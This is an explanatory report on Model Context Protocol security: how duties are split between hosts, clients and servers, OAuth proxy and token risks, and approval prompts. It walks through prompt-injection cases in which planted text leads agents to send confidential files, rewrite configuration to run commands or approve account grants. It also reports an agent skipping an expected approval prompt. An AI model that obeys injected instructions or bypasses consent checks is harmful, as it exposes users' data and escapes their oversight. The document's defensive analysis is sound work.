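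Guarantees of this kind block some useful work. They cover only what a developer can express as a rule, so the accuracy of Ana's summary still depends on the model. The code that enforces a rule can also be wrong, as it was in GitHub's Lockdown mode.

The two sides are closer in practice than this suggests, because OpenAI's refund limits are also a constraint outside the model. They disagree about whether a model may be the last check before a harmful action. A low measured rate of successful attacks and some monitoring seem sufficient for actions the user can easily reverse, such as adding an appointment to a calendar. They don't seem sufficient for sending a confidential contract to a new address, because the published rates come from other tasks and other attackers, and one failure would be permanent. The host should use ordinary software to make that decision, or ask Ana.

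## How the Model Context Protocol divides security duties

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the host decides whether a tool call goes ahead, so it would decide whether Ana's contract may go to a new address. The host also chooses which servers to connect and controls what passes between them. Few of these duties are binding requirements, and MCP provides no way to check whether a host carries them out. The July 2026 revision removed some risks but added others that developers of hosts and servers have to handle.

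### What each role controls

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the host creates the clients, controls their permission to connect, enforces consent, and combines the servers' output into one context for the model. Each client keeps its server's traffic separate from the rest, so a server sees only what its client sends. The client declares in every request which protocol features it supports. MCP calls these features "capabilities", but they are unrelated to the unforgeable references that Hardy calls by the same name.

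This separation covers only the connections. Text from Ana's mail server and from the server that fetches web pages still ends up together in the model's context. If the supplier's page leads the model to search her mailbox, the request reaches the mail server through the right client and looks like any other. Both clients have worked as intended, and only the host could have detected that a stranger's text led to the search.

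Convenience was another reason for this division. The architecture's first design principle is that servers should be "extremely easy to build", with the host handling the complicated coordination. That probably helped MCP spread, but it also means that a server's developer may have thought very little about security.

An older feature called sampling weakened the separation between servers. It lets a server ask the host's model to write text, and the server could also ask the host to include context from all connected servers. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists both sampling and this option as deprecated, so new software shouldn't adopt them. Sampling will keep working for at least a year.

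### How binding each duty is

The Model Context Protocol specification adopts BCP 14, a convention for internet standards in which MUST marks an absolute requirement and SHOULD marks a recommendation that developers may set aside for good reasons. The words have these meanings "when, and only when, they appear in all capitals". A lower-case "must" has its ordinary English meaning, so a developer can ignore it and still conform to the specification.

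The table lists the main security duties from the front page, the architecture page, the tools page and Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026).

| Role named | Duty | Force | Page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Get the user's consent before exposing their data to a server | "must", lower case | Front page |
| Host | Get the user's consent before any tool call | "must", lower case | Front page |
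| Host | Enforce the boundaries between servers | Plain prose | Architecture |
| Implementors | Build robust consent and authorization flows | SHOULD | Front page |
| Applications | Keep a person in the loop who can refuse tool calls | SHOULD | Tools |
| Client | Keep servers separate | Plain prose | Architecture |
| Client | Treat tool annotations as untrusted, unless the server is trusted | MUST | Tools |
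| Client | Ask before sensitive operations, and show the user a tool's inputs | SHOULD | Tools |
| Client | Validate tool results before the model receives them | SHOULD | Tools |
| Client | Log tool use | SHOULD | Tools |
| Server | Validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls, sanitise outputs | MUST | Tools |
| Server | Not rely on earlier requests to establish who the client is | MUST NOT | Overview |
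| Server | Check the caller's rights whenever a call refers to stored state | "should", lower case | Tools |
| Client and server | Not automatically fetch outside files that a tool's schema refers to | MUST NOT | Overview |
| Client and server | Follow MCP's authorization rules when using HTTP | SHOULD | Overview |
| Client and server | Not use self-reported names for security decisions | SHOULD NOT | Overview |

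The client is part of the host, so the distinction between them matters less here than it seems. For example, showing a user a tool's inputs requires a window on their screen, which the host controls. Still, none of the duties that name the host uses the capitalised MUST that marks a binding requirement. Servers have more binding duties, even though the architecture leaves the hardest decisions to the host.

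Mohiuddin goes further in an Internet-Draft from June 2026 (a proposal that anyone can submit to the internet's main standards body), saying that the specification has no normative security requirements. The tools page contradicts this, since it has four for servers in a single list, but each is only a few words long and doesn't define what would be enough. It would be more accurate to say that few of the requirements are specific enough to test.

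### The wording on consent

The specification's front page says that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but also that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", so implementors SHOULD build robust consent flows. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification already used the lower-case "must" for consent, and the front page still had it on 14 July 2026, two weeks before the final revision.

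In the final revision, the Model Context Protocol tools page confirms that consent is only a recommendation. It says there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse tool calls, and that the protocol doesn't require any particular way of involving the user. A host can therefore disregard even the most forceful sentence about consent without breaking the standard.

The pages also differ on which calls need consent. The front page requires it for any tool call, while the tools page recommends confirmation for "operations" in one place and only for "sensitive operations" in another. Suppose Ana's assistant reads her calendar without asking but asks before it sends a message. It follows the narrowest version but arguably breaks the broadest, unless the permission she gave when she connected her accounts counts as explicit consent to every later call, which the text leaves unclear.

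The specification is right that the protocol can't enforce consent. A server that receives a tool call can't tell whether a person approved it, because the message is the same either way. But this doesn't explain why the consent rule is written in lower case, since the specification says clients MUST treat annotations as untrusted, and a server can't observe that either. The drafters may have wanted to allow agents that run unattended, for which asking before every call would defeat the purpose. The wording may also have had little scrutiny, since the front page of the June 2026 release-candidate text still described extensions as negotiated "during initialization", a step that the revision abolished.

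A capitalised MUST in the standard would make it easier to hold a host's developer to account, though it wouldn't make a careless host safe. A researcher could report a missing approval prompt as a violation, and a company could demand conformance before buying the product.

### Whether software meets the binding duties

Even a MUST requirement has limited effect if nobody can say what it means. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) tested whether an official MCP software development kit (SDK), a library for building clients and servers, met the duty to sanitise tool outputs. Five texts with planted instructions passed through it unchanged, which the paper classes as a direct failure to conform.

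That classification is debatable. The duty falls on servers, and a general-purpose library can't identify which sentences in an email are harmful. Ana's mail server could remove hidden text, as GitHub's server does, but it couldn't safely remove every sentence that reads like an instruction. The result is better evidence that "sanitize" is too vague for a binding requirement.

Developers have also missed more precise requirements. *MCPGuard* (2026) compared two official SDKs with the specification and found 27 mismatches in message structure, all confirmed by tests, and five in behaviour. In some cases, an SDK accepted a message without a required field and filled in a default value, so the application couldn't tell that the sender had omitted it. Both SDKs failed to enforce the same five structural rules, which suggests that some parts of the specification are hard to implement. A missing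 field isn't necessarily a security flaw, but developers may reasonably assume that an official SDK rejects invalid messages, and so leave out a necessary check.

### From sessions to handles

Before July 2026, a client and server began with a handshake, after which the server could issue a session identifier for the client to include in every later request. Someone who stole the identifier might be able to take over the session. The identifier also tied the client to one copy of the server, unless all the copies shared a store of sessions. The project removed sessions mainly so that large services could send each request to any copy. The change also improved security, because there is no longer a protocol session to steal.

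Some tasks still need a server to keep information between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket. In the new design, the server returns a handle, an ordinary piece of text such as a basket number, and the model includes it in later calls. Model Context Protocol (2026) presents this as an improvement on hidden session data, because the model can see the handle and pass it from one tool to another. But the handle is then part of the model's context, so planted text could supply a different handle, and an agent that leaks its context could leak the handle too.

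The tools page describes a handle as "a name, not a capability", and here "capability" does have Hardy's meaning. The server should check on every call that the caller is allowed to use that basket. Without the check, anyone who learned the number of another customer's basket could change it, and the server would be a confused deputy much like Hardy's compiler. A server without a login can't check who is calling, so the handle works for anyone who has it. The page therefore recommends long random handles that expire. None of this guidance is binding. The Agentic AI Foundation warns that if a handle becomes "a magic token with unlimited power", the developer has only moved the risk from one layer to another.

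Even a correct permission check does not prevent every wrong action. If Ana has two open orders with the same shop, and text on a web page leads the model to change the wrong one, the server's check will pass because she has a right to change both.

### Other changes in July 2026

A server sometimes needs to ask the user a question in the middle of a call. The protocol now allows this only while the server is handling a request from the client, so an idle server can't ask the user anything. Earlier versions only recommended this limit. Supabase, a database company, has said it wants to use these questions to confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data. This lets server makers add their own check, but the answer comes back through the client, and the server can't verify whether it came from the user or the host.

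Requests over the web must now carry the tool's name in a header as well as in the body of the message, and servers reject a request if the two names don't match. A company can use the header to block a tool at its network gateway, whichever host its employees use. The gateway could stop Ana's assistant from sending any messages, but it couldn't distinguish the summary she asked for from one that a stranger's text had prompted, because it doesn't receive the conversation.

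MCP doesn't verify the names that clients and servers report for themselves. Two servers may each offer a tool called `search`, so the tools page recommends that hosts add a server identifier to tell them apart. The server's self-reported name can't reliably distinguish them, because another server may use the same one. The NSA describes how such name collisions have allowed outsiders' code or data to replace legitimate code or data.

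Akamai, a company that sells network security, credits the revision with ending session hijacking, unsolicited questions from servers and weak authentication methods. That is slightly generous, because software that still uses the older protocol keeps the older risks. Akamai also sees new risks in the state that applications now manage, in interactive interfaces and in long-running tasks. Tasks also raise a question about consent, because the Tasks extension lets a server decide to run a call in the background, and Ana's approval may be hours old when the work finishes. The project removed the command for listing tasks because, without sessions, it couldn't safely limit the list to the right tasks.

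### Interfaces that servers supply

MCP Apps, an optional extension, lets a server supply an interactive page, such as a form or chart, which the host displays in the conversation. The Model Context Protocol documentation requires the page to run in a sandboxed iframe, a browser frame with restricted access to what surrounds it. Servers declare their pages in advance so hosts can review them. A page communicates with the host through messages that the host can log.

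According to the release-candidate announcement, anything a user starts from such a page takes "the same audit and consent path as a direct tool call". The host decides how strict that path is. The proposal that Model Context Protocol (2025) published the previous November says hosts "can require" approval for these calls, so approval is optional.

The sandbox keeps the page from reading the rest of Ana's conversation, but it can't stop her from typing a password into a form that looks like part of the assistant. Akamai warns about this kind of phishing. A host could reduce the danger by showing which server a form came from, as long as it took the name from its own records and not from the server. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, an app can also request access to the camera or microphone and load material from outside sites it has listed. Each load makes a web request,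 which is another outbound channel for the host to control.

### The case for relying on hosts

The main argument for giving these duties to the host is that only the host has the necessary information. It has the user's request, the full conversation and the list of connected servers, and every tool call passes through it. In the WhatsApp test, the maker of the WhatsApp server couldn't have known that a malicious server was connected to the same agent.

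Server makers have accordingly limited what they take responsibility for. HashiCorp makes Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys. Its *Security model for Vault MCP server* warns about tool poisoning, rug pulls and shadowing, but excludes concerns about the underlying AI model from its threat model. This is reasonable, since HashiCorp doesn't choose the model or the other servers. That leaves the host to deal with a model that follows a stranger's instructions to fetch a password.

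Another reason to build protections into hosts is that servers far outnumber the widely used hosts, and many server makers will never hire a security specialist. A protection built into a host such as ChatGPT or Claude covers everyone who uses that product, whichever servers they add. Web browsers are a precedent, because they stop one site from reading another's pages without relying on either site to behave well.

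Hosts are well placed to protect users, but how well they do so varies. In tests reported by *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026), Claude Desktop and Cline protected users best and Cursor worst. A separate comparative analysis in the paper gave a somewhat different ranking, with Claude Code and Langflow among the lower-risk products but not Cline. When two research methods give different answers, an ordinary buyer has little chance of choosing well. The paper attributes most of the weaknesses to basic design decisions, such as having no sandbox, rather than to coding mistakes. Hosts change quickly, so the ranking from March 2026 may no longer hold.

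A host can meet many of its duties by asking the user, so relying on hosts often means relying on users too. The front page says that users must "understand all data access and operations", which no host can guarantee. The March paper likewise advises people with high-risk tools to strip imperative language from the tools' responses, which few would know how to do. Better approval prompts can help, but they can't make up for what Ana doesn't know.

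### The National Security Agency's criticism

In its May 2026 guidance, the NSA calls MCP's design "flexible and underspecified". It concludes that security is "highly dependent on implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees", and cites the project's own admission about enforcement as evidence. Its more specific complaints are that MCP doesn't define how to link a session to an identity, has no way to exchange role-based permissions at the start, can't verify that messages are encrypted or unaltered, and leaves most decisions about audit logs to implementers.

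The guidance cites the November 2025 revision, so the July changes have made part of it out of date. The complaint about sessions no longer applies to software that uses the new version. Servers can also tailor their list of tools to a caller's permissions, which partly addresses the complaint about roles. The criticism of consent and logging still applies, since both remain recommendations. The NSA advises organisations to add controls outside the protocol.

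Servers normally act on clients' requests, so it is harder to accept the NSA's claim that MCP reverses the usual pattern because its servers query things and act for clients. That description better fits MCP's sampling feature, in which the server makes requests of the host's model. The project is now phasing sampling out.

The NSA compares MCP to early web protocols, which were similarly loose. The web's history suggests that relying on hosts can work. Browser makers keep sites apart even though the protocol that carries web pages doesn't force them to. They have agreed on detailed rules for doing this and test their browsers against shared suites. MCP has no comparable rules for what a host must keep apart. It does have a conformance suite, and new standards proposals now need a matching test before they can become final. Such tests can check the messages between clients and servers much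 more easily than what a user sees before clicking "Allow".

### The dispute over OX Security's report

The sharpest disagreement over who is responsible for security concerns how hosts start servers on a user's own computer. MCP uses a connection called stdio for these local servers, and the SDK starts them by running a command from the host's configuration. An outsider who can change the configuration can therefore choose which program runs with the host's privileges.

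In April 2026, OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* called this a "critical, systemic vulnerability". OX's researchers found the weakness in ten products and ran commands on six live platforms. They also got a test entry into nine of eleven MCP registries, where people look for servers to install. In Windsurf, a code editor, planted text could lead the agent to change the configuration. The editor then ran the new command without asking, according to bdtechtalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. CSO Online's *RCE by design* (2026) described the problem as one of unsafe defaults.

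OX Security asked Anthropic to change the official SDKs so that they would run only commands on an approved list, or only programs declared in a manifest. By OX Security's account, Anthropic declined, saying that the behaviour was expected, that the way stdio runs commands is a secure default, and that developers are responsible for sanitising what they pass to it. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* similarly says that a malicious local server can already run any code "by virtue of being run", and that the stdio connection "is not a sandbox". Anyone who wants a local server to have fewer privileges has to isolate it themselves.

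The maintainers have a good point, because a function for starting programs has to start programs. Most of the ten products were at fault because they let outsiders supply the command, much as Hardy's compiler let a user supply the name of the billing file. ARMO, another security company, accepts that the bugs in these products were real but disputes OX Security's framing. One product on OX Security's list, Upsonic, already had a list of approved commands, and the researchers found a way round it, which weakens the case for such lists.

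OX Security's best argument is that so many teams made the same mistake. The default is therefore probably part of the cause, and one change to the SDKs would protect more people than ten separate repairs. OX Security listed only three of the ten products as patched. An SDK that ran only declared programs, unless a developer deliberately turned this restriction off, would have caught many of these errors, but it would also have broken some existing set-ups. It might not have helped in Windsurf if the agent could also edit the declarations.

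The headline numbers are much less persuasive. The figure of "up to 200,000" servers doesn't show how many of them an outsider could take over, because that depends on whether the outsider can reach the configuration. The 150 million figure counts downloads, not installations. OX Security sells a product that detects this problem, and Anthropic has an interest in defending a protocol it created and uses in its own hosts.

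### Whom the companies hold responsible

According to bdtechtalks, Anthropic, LangChain and Microsoft all replied that the behaviour was by design, but they assigned responsibility differently. Anthropic, which makes Claude Desktop and Claude Code, left it to developers who use the SDKs. LangChain, whose toolkit is one layer closer to the finished product, left it to application developers. The makers of code editors, including Microsoft with Visual Studio Code, said users must decide whether to trust a workspace (a project folder and its settings).

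| Company | What it makes | Who should prevent the problem, by its account |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Hosts, and the original MCP | Developers who use the SDKs |
| LangChain | A toolkit for building agents | Authors of applications |
| Microsoft | Hosts, including a code editor | Users, by trusting only safe workspaces |
| HashiCorp | A server for passwords and keys | Not itself, where the fault is in the model |

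These four statements do not fully describe what responsibility the companies accept. HashiCorp's is about its own server, not OX Security's report, and the other three cover only starting local programs. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak itself, and Claude Desktop requires the user's approval before each tool call by default. Companies seem more willing to take responsibility when they run the whole service, as Microsoft does with Copilot, than when users choose the servers and settings.

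That boundary is defensible if the user really does choose, as a developer does when opening a stranger's project and agreeing to trust it. In the Windsurf case, the developer had no choice, because the agent changed the settings and the editor ran the command without asking for approval.

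## Tokens and consent on the server side

An MCP server that gives access to private accounts has to check each caller's permission itself, because anyone on the internet can send it a request. Authorization is optional in MCP, but servers that support it must meet several requirements, one of which addresses a problem the MCP documents call the "confused deputy". This problem is narrower than the failures discussed so far, and it can happen without a language model, because the fault is in how a server tracks a user's consent.

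### One identity for many clients

To access a user's account, an application sends the user's browser to an authorization server, the service that signs users in and issues access tokens. The application identifies itself with a client ID. If the user agrees, the authorization server sends the browser to the application's return address with a short-lived code, and the application exchanges the code for a token.

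Some MCP servers are proxies that connect many clients to one outside service. Each client has its own ID at the proxy, but the proxy may use a single ID at the outside service for all of them. Ana might connect her assistant to an online file store through such a proxy. When the file store prompts her, she agrees to let the proxy read her files, and the file store saves a cookie in her browser to skip the prompt next time. Ana meant to give access to her assistant, but the file store has recorded her consent to the proxy.

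Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists four conditions that together create the vulnerability:

- The proxy uses one fixed client ID at the outside service.
- New clients can register themselves with the proxy automatically.
- The outside service remembers the user's first approval with a cookie.
- The proxy doesn't get the user's consent for each client before it forwards the request.

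If all four conditions hold, an outsider can register a client with the proxy and get Ana to open a link that starts a new authorization. The file store finds its cookie and skips the consent page. The proxy then sends a code to the outsider's return address, and the outsider can use it to reach Ana's files through the proxy.

This meets Siu and colleagues' narrow condition for a confused deputy, because the proxy has access to the files and the outsider's client doesn't. As with Hardy's compiler, the request doesn't show whom the proxy is acting for. The file store can't correct this because it receives the same client ID whichever client started the request, so only the proxy can tell its clients apart.

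### Why consent for each client works

The proxy must therefore keep its own record of which clients each user has approved, and check it before sending the user to the outside service. The check must come first because the file store may approve the request without showing Ana anything. If the outsider's client isn't in her record, the proxy stops and shows her its own consent page. The Model Context Protocol requires this page to name the client, list the access it requests at the outside service, and show the return address.

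The record has to name the specific client. If it said only that Ana had consented, the proxy would repeat the file store's mistake.

An outsider might also start an authorization in the name of Ana's real assistant, which she has approved. The proxy compares the return address in the request with the one the assistant registered and rejects the request if they differ at all, so the code can only go to the assistant. The match must be exact because a looser rule, such as one with wildcards, might accept an address that the assistant's maker doesn't control.

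Finally, the proxy must check that the reply from the file store belongs to a request Ana approved. It generates a random value for each request, stores it once she agrees, and accepts the reply only if it contains the same value. If the proxy stored the value before she agreed, a request that bypassed the consent page could still pass this check.

Ana still has to notice that something is wrong with the consent page. The client's name may not help her, because a client that registers itself can choose any name. The return address is more informative, but many servers don't show it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. Of these servers, 72 left the return address off the consent page, and 114 let an anonymous client register any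 return address.

These servers aren't a representative sample. Zhou and colleagues started with 2,428 OAuth servers and kept only those that allowed automatic registration and that they could test from start to finish. That excluded 316 servers with strict company access controls, which were probably better protected. Open registration is also partly meant to let strangers register an address, and the harm depends on what the user sees next. None of the study's nine types of flaw exactly matches the four conditions for the proxy problem. But 81 of the 119 servers passed users on to an outside service, so the setup that makes the problem possible is common.

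Of the 7,973 live servers that Zhou and colleagues found, 41% offered their tools without any authentication. Most of the ones they looked at were tests or demonstrations, but one gave anyone access to more than 5,000 customer records.

### Token passthrough and a token's audience

After Ana consents, a server may still need to call another service to do what she asked. MCP forbids token passthrough, in which the server forwards the token it received from her client, even though that would be the easiest way to make the call.

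Suppose Ana's company runs one MCP server for meeting notes and another for payroll, and both accept tokens from the company's login service. When her assistant connects to the notes server, its client requests a token and gives that server's address in the `resource` field, as Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires. The login service issues a token with the notes server as its audience. An attacker then breaks into the notes server, copies the token and presents it to the payroll server.

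| Check on Ana's token | At the notes server | At the payroll server |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company's login service issue it? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it still within its lifetime? | Yes | Yes |
| Is this server its audience? | Yes | No |

The token is genuine, so only the last check stops the thief from using it to read Ana's salary. Without that check, a break-in at the company's least protected server could expose the data on all the others.

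Suppose the notes server keeps its files with a separate storage service. If it forwarded Ana's token, the storage service would have to skip its own audience check and accept a token meant for the notes server. Anyone with such a token could then call the storage service directly and bypass the notes server's limits, such as a cap on the number of requests. The notes server's requests might also appear in the storage service's logs under someone else's identity, which would make a leak harder to investigate.

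Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), the notes server must instead use a separate token issued by the storage service's own authorization server. It can get one through token exchange, which *AI Identity* (2026) describes for agents. The agent presents its own credential and the user's token, and receives a new token that names both. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) contrasts this with impersonation, in which an outside service can't tell the agent from the user. With both names in the token, a log could record whether Ana or her assistant had opened a file.

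Audience binding works fully only if the authorization server supports the `resource` field. Clients must send the field whether or not the server supports it. If a token has no audience, the MCP server must confirm in some other way that the token was meant for it, or reject it. Audience binding also doesn't stop a thief from using a stolen notes token at the notes server until the token expires. The Model Context Protocol maintainers are working on a standard called DPoP for the next MCP release, planned for 30 March 2027. DPoP requires the caller to prove that it holds a secret key, so a copy of the token alone would be useless.

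### The July 2026 changes

A user can connect an MCP client to almost any server by giving it the server's address, so one client may deal with many authorization servers that its developer has never heard of. The July 2026 revision tightened several rules for this situation. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that OAuth developers had used all of these ideas for years.

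**Checking the issuer.** A client that uses several authorization servers may mistake one for another. In a mix-up attack, an attacker who controls one of these servers gets the client to send that server a code that an honest server issued. The IETF's *RFC 9207* defines a field, `iss`, in which an authorization server identifies itself when it replies. The client now has to record which server it is sending the user to and compare that record with `iss` before it sends the code. If the two differ by even one character, the client must reject the reply.

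The protection is incomplete because authorization servers don't have to include the field. If a server has announced that it includes the field, the client rejects any reply without it. Otherwise, the client continues even if the field is missing. In *SEP-2468*, the proposal behind the change, Lauber (2026) explains that not every authorization server sends the field yet and that a later version may require it. The older alternative was a different return address for each authorization server, but a client's published list of addresses can't cover every server it might connect to.

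Some clients store an ID and a secret from an authorization server. If an MCP server later switches to a different authorization server, a poorly written client might send the old secret to the new one, whose operator should not have it. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) now requires clients to store these credentials under the name of the server that issued them and to use them only with that server. After a switch, the client has to register again.

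In dynamic registration, a client automatically requests an ID and supplies its own name and return address. A malicious client can therefore call itself Claude Desktop, according to a 2025 Model Context Protocol article on client registration. The same application on two computers also usually registers twice, so an administrator can end up with thousands of records for one product.

The replacement is a client metadata document, a short file in which the client's maker lists the client's name and permitted return addresses. The file's web address is the client's ID. The authorization server fetches the file, checks that the ID in it matches the web address, and rejects any return address that isn't listed. An outsider could copy the name into a file on another website but couldn't add a return address to the real maker's file.

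The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project already recommended these documents in November 2025. In July it formally deprecated dynamic registration, which will keep working for at least a year. The standard behind the documents is unfinished. Parecki and Smith published another draft, *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (2026), in July, but the MCP specification still refers to an earlier one.

Metadata documents don't prevent all impersonation. A desktop application often uses a return address on the user's own computer, and a malicious program on the same computer could use that address too. The 2025 article suggests that the application maker's servers could sign a short-lived statement confirming that the application is genuine. In the meantime, authorization servers must show users the host name of the return address and should warn them if the address is on their own computer.

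The documents don't solve the proxy problem either. A proxy could still use one ID at the file store, and an outsider who published a document would still be a client Ana had never approved. The Model Context Protocol security page requires a proxy to get consent for each "dynamically registered client". Read literally, that rule leaves out clients that use a document. *Security Best Practices* requires a record of every approved client ID, and proxy developers would be wise to follow that broader rule.

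Under a July clarification, a client that needs more access during a task should request the new scopes together with the ones it already has. This prevents it from losing access it still needs. But over a long task, its token may come to permit much more than the current step requires, which could increase the damage if the agent is compromised.

### Authorization managed by an organisation

Under the standard process, each employee approves each server, though few employees can judge what a server will do with their data. An optional MCP extension, *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, lets the employer decide instead. Carleton (2026) announced on 18 June that the extension was stable and that Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta were adopting it.

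The extension relies on the company's identity provider, the system that employees use to log in. Ana signs in once. When her assistant needs the notes server, its client requests a signed statement about her from the identity provider. The provider checks the company's policy, which may depend on her role, and either issues the statement or refuses. If it issues the statement, the client exchanges it for an access token at the notes server's authorization server. Atlassian, which uses this method for its own tools, explains that each statement is for one authorization server, so it is limited in much the same way as a token with an audience.

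This lets a company block unvetted servers and makes it much easier to remove access when someone leaves. Model Context Protocol says that removal takes effect immediately in all clients. That is true of new tokens, but a token that Ana's assistant already has may work until it expires, because the identity provider doesn't control it.

InfoQ (2026) reports that the aim is to replace the separate consent prompts with a "zero-touch flow". Repeated prompts annoy people, and Ana probably wouldn't have read them all. But if she never sees one, she may not realise that her assistant can read her payroll records as well as her notes.

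### Identity and intent

None of these checks would stop text on the supplier's page from leading Ana's assistant to send her contract to a stranger. They establish who the caller is and what access it has, and the assistant is an approved client whose token allows it to read and send mail.

Stronger credentials wouldn't prevent the theft. As *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* explains, a token tied to a key shows that the caller has the key, but not that the model chose the tool for an authorised purpose. A token that names both Ana and her assistant would make the theft easier to trace, though it wouldn't name the supplier.

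In SC Media's *After the identity fix* (2026), Nik Kale, an engineer who works on standards for agent identity, proposes checking whether the user asked for an action. Software outside the model would sign a record of the user's request and the operation it calls for, and tools would refuse any call that didn't match the record. This would stop an agent from resetting a customer's password when the user had only asked for a document summary. It would be less useful to Ana, because she did ask her assistant to send a message, and a record that listed only the type of operation would also allow the assistant to send the contract to the stranger.

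Injected text can also make an agent approve a consent page against the user's intent. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, tested agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 that operate a browser in which the user is already signed in. In all 73 runs without a defence, the agent read a page with planted text and then took an action the user had not asked for. It either approved a third party's access to the user's account or registered an outside address to receive the account's billing events. When Hossen told Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task could authorise a grant, 7 of 10 attacks on the consent page still succeeded.

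A proxy with a perfect consent record would still store such an approval as Ana's own. According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) roadmap in November 2026, MCP's authorization "assumes a person with a browser at consent time". The maintainers are discussing ways for a client to show that a person is present.

Hossen then gave the service a list, fixed before the agent started, of exactly what the user's task authorised. The agents still sent the unauthorised requests, but the service rejected them in all 70 runs. It also allowed the action in all 73 control runs in which the user had asked for it. The test service required no login or extra confirmation, so a real service that required a password might have blocked some of the attacks without a list.

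Obtaining the list is the harder problem. Hossen's set-up supplied it, but a real system would have to infer it from what the user typed. In the billing test, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks and named no address, so the list was empty. The service would have rejected the planted address, but also a genuine one that the user wanted the agent to find and register.

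## User consent and approval prompts

Ana knows whether she wants her assistant to send a contract, so the host can ask her with an approval prompt, which is a request to allow or refuse a tool call. MCP recommends these prompts but doesn't require them. How well a prompt protects Ana depends on how much a single "yes" covers, what the prompt shows, and whether she reads it.

### Four kinds of consent

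| Ana agrees to | Example | What she hasn't decided |
|---|---|---|
| Connect a server | Add the mail server to her assistant | Which of its tools the assistant may use, and when |
| Allow a tool | "Always Allow" for sending messages | Who receives a message, or what is in it |
| Make one call | Send this summary to Maria now | Anything about the next message |
| Make a class of calls | Send summaries of public web pages to colleagues | Any message outside that class |

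MCP hosts usually offer the middle two, as "Always Allow" and "Allow Once". *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes how "Always Allow" can cover more than the user intended. For example, a user who is tired of prompts clicks "Always Allow" when an agent tries to search a sales folder for prices. Later the agent searches the user's whole home directory. The host doesn't ask again, because it recorded permission for the search tool without limiting it to the sales folder. As with Hardy's compiler, the permission isn't tied to the purpose it was given for.

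Consent to a class of calls would keep that tie. Li, Khabra and colleagues built ConLeash, which offers choices such as "this folder only" and asks again when a call goes beyond the user's choice. In a study of 16 people, participants gave a standing permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with ordinary prompts, but every standing permission in ConLeash had a limit. ConLeash also let 41.9% of calls through under permissions the user had already given.

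Deciding whether a new call belongs to the class is difficult. ConLeash has a language model describe each call and then applies fixed rules to the description. This takes almost five seconds per call without caching, and a wrong description can make ConLeash prompt the user needlessly or fail to prompt when it should.

### What an approval prompt must show

Consent is informed only if the prompt shows the tool, the real arguments, the recipient and the consequence. The prompt has to show the arguments in full, because in the WhatsApp test the stolen text was out of view. The arguments have to come from the call itself, not from the model's description of it. If they change after the user approves them, the host has to ask again.

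The consequence of an action is the hardest part to show because it can depend on earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Planted text leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, file name and recipient all look right, so the user would have to know what the agent had put in the file to see a reason to refuse.

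The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The real arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
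| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Stating the consequence may have reduced unsafe approvals further, but the study was too small to be sure. The adjusted estimate was 7.9 percentage points fewer than with the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. Stating the consequence made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. In those cases, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either prompt.

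Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, although reviewing was their only task. Ana would be in the middle of other work and would rarely see an unsafe request, so she might well do worse. The prompt could also mislead her if the host's record of where the file came from was wrong. Hossain and colleagues haven't yet tested whether people notice such errors.

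### Whether approval makes the user responsible

If a company argues that the user is responsible for the results of a call because the user approved it when the host asked, it is assuming that the user saw the call, understood it, paid attention to it, and had a usable alternative to approving it.

Many users approve tool calls automatically and never see them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval was a factor in 80, and some of those users had turned off all prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (text commands that control a computer).

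A host may also skip a prompt that the user expects. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot, when set to "Needs approval", created an email draft without asking, apparently because an automated reviewer had allowed the action. An unsent draft does little harm, but Michael and Roesner found no way to turn this behaviour off except by blocking the tool.

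Users can see a call without understanding what it will do. In 31 of the 290 reports, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effects. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but the user is approving whatever the script contains. Extra effort doesn't always help. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people overseeing coding agents. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never did the check that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence hardly varied between tasks, although their success at finding defects varied a lot.

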